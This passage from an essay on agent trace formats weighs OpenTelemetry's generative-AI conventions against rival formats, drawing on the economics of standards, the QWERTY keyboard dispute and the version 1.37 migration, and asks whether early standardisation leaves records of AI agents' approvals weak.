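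Expectations of this kind may already be helping OpenTelemetry. The AI monitoring company Arthur built its platform on the rival OpenInference format and recommends that format for complex agents. Yet Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) describes the OpenTelemetry conventions as "on a clear path to becoming the broad ecosystem default".

An invented example shows how users can get stuck. Suppose 100 tools write or read agent traces, all in an old format. To each tool's owner, a format is worth its quality plus 0.1 for every other tool that uses it. The old format's quality is 3, and a new format's is 8.

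| Situation | Value to the tool's owner |
|---|---|
| All 100 tools use the old format | 3 + 0.1 × 99 = 12.9 |
| One tool switches alone | 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8 |
| All 100 tools switch | 8 + 0.1 × 99 = 17.9 |

Every owner would gain 5 if all the tools moved together, but an owner who moves alone loses 4.9. If k others have already moved, switching pays when

8 + 0.1k > 3 + 0.1(99 − k)

This simplifies to k > 24.5. Once 25 owners have moved, each remaining owner gains by following. The old format stays in use if nobody can get the first 25 to move.

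Farrell and Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) examined whether users in this position would stay with the old standard. If they all want the new standard equally and know it, they will switch, because the first to move can be confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure how much the others want it, each may be willing to follow but not to lead, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. Communication between users can solve part of the problem.

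Farrell and Saloner's next paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), considered changes that have to happen gradually. It found that early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. It also described the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which a new standard strands people who still use the old one. If 60 of the 100 tools switched, the other 40 would each be left with 3 + 0.1 × 39 = 6.9 instead of 12.9. Companies with in-house trace formats that are hard to replace could be in that group.

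The number of users makes a large difference. With the same qualities and the same 0.1 per user, the number of others who have to move first rises steeply:

| Tools in total | Others who must move before switching pays |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 200 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 475 |

With 50 tools, even a lone switcher gains slightly, getting 8 instead of 7.9. The table probably overstates the problem for very large groups, because Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before. Still, it gives people who want a stronger format a reason to act early.

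A converter, or dual emission, in which a tool writes both formats at once, can remove much of the first mover's loss. If a converter let the other 99 tools read the new format but preserved only half the value of being compatible with them, a lone switcher would get 8 + 4.95 = 12.95, slightly more than it would get by staying. With dual emission, if the duplicate data lowered its score by 1 point, the first mover would still have at least 11.9, a loss of 1 instead of 4.9.

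*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four routes to compatibility: uncoordinated adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. Agent traces have already been through at least three of these. Traceloop and Arize published formats independently, OpenTelemetry set up a working group, and the normalizer now converts between the resulting formats.

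### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins the story with Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, only about 5,000 QWERTY machines existed in the United States. By the mid-1890s other designs had removed the original reason for the layout, but the industry was settling on it anyway.

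David gives three reasons why QWERTY became hard to change. First, a keyboard is useful only with a typist who knows its layout. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for an office to run QWERTY machines. Third, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, because changing a keyboard was cheap and relearning a layout was hard.

Something similar could happen with traces. A developer can rename an attribute in an afternoon, but customers, like the typists, then have to adapt, correcting every search, alert and dashboard that used the old name. The developer therefore has good reason not to change it.

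David shows why early events matter so much by comparing the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time. In the version he applies to keyboards, where the advantage of popularity grows without limit, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour it will be.

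In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that the keyboard was a poor example because they found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and described its faults in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*.

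The 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 given more training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report measured the two gains differently. It used single first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a later test for the US government, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then improved more slowly than a matched group on QWERTY.

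Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that economic models leave out entrepreneurs, who can profit by helping users leave a bad standard, for example by training them. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product. David defended his position in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), but he can no longer rely on the Navy study as heavily as he first did.

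This challenges the assumption that the new format is worth 8, but not the arithmetic in the example of the 100 tools. If the new format's quality were 3.2, everyone would gain only 0.2 by moving, and the old format's survival would need no special explanation.

The quality of an agent trace format depends on who is judging it. A format that records approvals and signatures might be worth 8 to an auditor but only 3 to the shop, whose developers rarely need either. If all 100 companies adopted it, each would still get a value of 12.9, so they would have no reason to organise a move. This problem differs from lock-in because the people choosing the format are content with the one they have. An entrepreneur could profit from solving the problem only if auditors, customers or insurers were willing to pay for better records.

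### The change from version 1.36 to 1.37

In 2025 OpenTelemetry changed the structure of recorded messages in a format people were already using. Under the earlier conventions, each message in a conversation was a separate event. If the refund agent's instrumentation recorded the whole history with each of its three model calls, it would produce 3, 5 and 7 events, or 15 in all. From version 1.37, three attributes hold the system instructions, input messages and output messages. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* explains that these attributes can go on the span or in a single event for each call. The same run would therefore need at most three events.

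Software written for the old structure finds nothing in the new one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* therefore set out a transition plan. Existing instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier should go on doing so by default, and its developers should let operators choose the newer conventions through an environment variable:

```
OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN=gen_ai_latest_experimental
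```

An operator who turns on this setting gets the newest version that the library supports instead of the old one. Keeping the old format as the default protects people who don't read release notes, since an update can't suddenly empty their dashboards, but it also means the old format persists wherever nobody changes the setting.

OpenTelemetry's own Python library for tracing OpenAI calls, for example, added optional support for version 1.37 of the vocabulary in release 2.4b0, but OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* gives version 1.30.0 as the default. A company could therefore install this release and still record its model calls in the older vocabulary. OpenTelemetry warns that unless users turn on the newer version, the library does not capture details that later versions introduced.

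OpenTelemetry gave users more help in an earlier transition, when it declared its conventions for HTTP, the protocol behind web requests, stable in 2023. According to OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic convention stability migration*, the same variable accepts `http` for the new names only, or `http/dup` for both the old and new names. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic conventions declared stable* says the project intended to use a similar strategy for other conventions, but the generative AI plan has no equivalent of `dup`. The reason may be storage, because a duplicate of a long conversation takes up far more space than a duplicate of a web address.

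Even with dual emission, users have to update whatever relies on the old names. Honeycomb's *Migrate to Stabilized OpenTelemetry HTTP Semantic Conventions* advises them to emit both sets while they update their alerts, dashboards, calculated fields, sampling rules and collector settings, before turning off the old names. Library support also varies. Honeycomb lists one Microsoft web library that moved entirely to the new HTTP names after a few releases, and another that supports neither the setting nor the new names.

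Some AI projects write both sets of names without waiting for an official option. Groves found that OpenLLMetry keeps its older attributes alongside the standard ones, and that LiteLLM, which gives programs one interface to many models, writes both the old and new names for the provider. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal for the web publishing system's AI module, would write both sets of names for every user, with version 2.0 as the target for removing the old ones. Until then, anyone who added up both of the module's token counters would count every token twice.

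Other developers switched quickly. In September 2025, stephentoub (2025) submitted a change to move Microsoft's AI library for .NET from version 1.36 of the OpenTelemetry conventions to version 1.37, which was still a draft. By May 2026, Groves counted Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft's Agent Framework among the frameworks that produced the new structure themselves. He also said that OpenTelemetry now had almost two different sets of conventions.

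The defaults seem slow to change, but not strongly locked in. Developers accepted a disruptive change because it made conversations easier to search, which helped them and their customers. An approval field would mostly help other people, so the speed of this change is only weak evidence that developers would accept such a field too. The transition also has no end date. OpenTelemetry promised to update the transition plan before declaring the conventions stable, and the conventions were still in development in early December 2026.

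### Does early standardisation fix weak auditability?

The claim that early standardisation fixes weak auditability depends on four premises:

1. The first widely used standard serves debugging.
2. Buyers and regulators adopt it as their measure of an adequate record.
3. The fields that matter most for oversight are optional, and operators leave them off.
4. Stronger requirements become too costly to add later.

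The changes up to version 1.41 are good evidence for the first premise, because they helped developers but added nothing about who authorised an action. The best reply is that debugging and investigation need much of the same information. Tool arguments, for example, can help a developer diagnose a failed call and an investigator trace a misdirected refund. But investigators also need records of permissions and protection against editing, which developers seldom need to fix a bug.

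Buyers seem to want the standard. Greptime cites a 2026 survey by Elastic in which 89% of those using OpenTelemetry in production rated vendors' compliance with it as "critical" or "very important". But Elastic sells monitoring software, the respondents had already chosen OpenTelemetry, and the figure appears to concern the project as a whole, not its conventions for AI. It is also little evidence of what buyers expect a trace to contain, since a vendor can comply by emitting an agent span with only two attributes.

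There is weaker evidence that regulators will make an early standard hard to change. European lawmakers have not required OpenTelemetry's conventions, and the draft logging standard deliberately avoids a fixed schema. Regulators might still come to accept ordinary OpenTelemetry traces because most companies have them, particularly if a future standard that creates a presumption of conformity requires nothing more.

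Operators' use of optional fields is harder to judge. Recording message content is off by default, but Greptime, which sells a database that can store such content, reports that most teams running AI in production eventually keep it in external storage, with a reference on the span. Greptime gives no figures. If it is right, many operators change the setting when they need the text. They can't do the same for approvals, because the conventions have no approval field.

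Whether stronger requirements come too late depends on the kind of change.

| Change to the standard | What existing users must do |
|---|---|
| Add an optional approval field | Nothing |
| Rename or restructure a field | Update every search, alert and dashboard that uses it |
| Require an approver for every payment | Find out who approved each payment and record it |
| Require a signature on every trace | Decide who signs, protect the key and stop later alterations |

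Versioning works well for optional fields, such as those OpenTelemetry added after version 1.37, because users who don't want them can mostly ignore them. It also helps with renamed fields, as long as each trace includes the version number of the standard it follows.

A required signature would be much harder to add, because operators expect a collector to rename attributes and remove personal data after a span leaves the program. If the program had signed the span, any of those changes would invalidate the signature. The shop could sign the span after the collector has processed it, but the signature would then protect only the collector's output. The shop would probably do better to keep a separate signed record for each payment, as Emirdag's draft allows, and leave the debugging standard as it is.

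The argument is most convincing when a field is easy to add as an option but hard to make compulsory. An optional approval field is easy to add because nobody has to fill it in, but many traces would lack it for the same reason. Operators who don't handle payments would resist making it compulsory for everyone.

Even if the standard doesn't require payment spans to name an approver, a large buyer such as a bank can refuse any agent whose spans omit one. An early standard therefore makes weak records likely when nobody outside the industry insists on more detail, but the records can still improve later.

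The four premises also don't show that waiting would have produced something better. Without OpenTelemetry's conventions, companies would have gone on using vendors' formats built for evaluation and debugging. Those formats often keep more text, but they don't consistently record who authorised an action either.

### Why several formats might be better

Competing formats let people try different ideas before everyone has to use the same one. Arthur prefers OpenInference because it changes quickly and records more detail by default, especially about retrieval. Arthur has an interest in the format's success, and part of its comparison was already out of date when it was published in June 2026. It says that OpenTelemetry lacks comparable support for retrieval, but version 1.40 had already added a retrieval span.

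One format can adopt ideas from another. According to Groves, the developers of Pydantic AI wrote their own extensions for recording evaluations, and OpenTelemetry adopted them in version 1.38. He mentions this in a single line, so it is unclear how much the working group changed the extensions. OpenTelemetry may also have borrowed the retrieval span from OpenInference, which had one first, but the order alone doesn't prove it.

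For oversight, the best argument for variety is that it exposes gaps. If every company used the same fields and none of them recorded approvals, an investigator might never notice the omission. Anthropic's approval event shows that software can record this information, which makes its absence from the standard tool span easy to see. Similarly, the missing policy in the OpenTelemetry example from Solozobov's pilot stood out because some of the other examples included one.

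Variety gives less protection when the formats have similar origins. Ten formats designed by ten groups of developers could easily omit the same things. A format designed by accident investigators or auditors would probably reveal more than another debugging format.

Arthur also claims that a company stays portable with either format because both run on OpenTelemetry, but this is true only of the transport, not of the attribute names. Groves warns that proprietary attributes tie a company to one backend, and that the company would have to instrument its software again to leave.

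### The cost of waiting

While the formats compete, people have to write and maintain adapters to handle the differences. zxzinn complained that Vercel's AI SDK used its own names and left the kind of each span as "UNKNOWN", so other companies' tools needed an adapter to identify each span's type.

Waiting for a standard causes some permanent losses. For example, companies discard parts of a refund's record because they have no common sampling rule. Experimenting with rival formats for identifiers and sampling rules would also teach people fairly little, because these mainly need to be the same for everyone.

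Vendors can't always be relied on to end the wait. Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make people better off overall, while smaller companies tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer, reviewing the later research, concluded that companies probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favoured policies that encourage compatibility. Anthropic's decision to export traces to a dozen outside products shows that a large company may support compatibility. But Anthropic sells access to models, so it loses little whichever monitoring tool its customers choose.

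The draft audit formats still disagree on basic points, which is a stronger reason to wait before standardising how a trace represents authority. Sharif has already had to revise his format. If OpenTelemetry had adopted one of these designs in early 2026, it might already have to replace it.

OpenTelemetry could add a simple optional field for approvals now and replace it if a better design emerged. The field would hold the identifier of the approved tool call, the decision, and the person or program that made it. Users of the conventions already expect names to change while the status is "Development". After a stable release, every change to the field would need its own transition plan.
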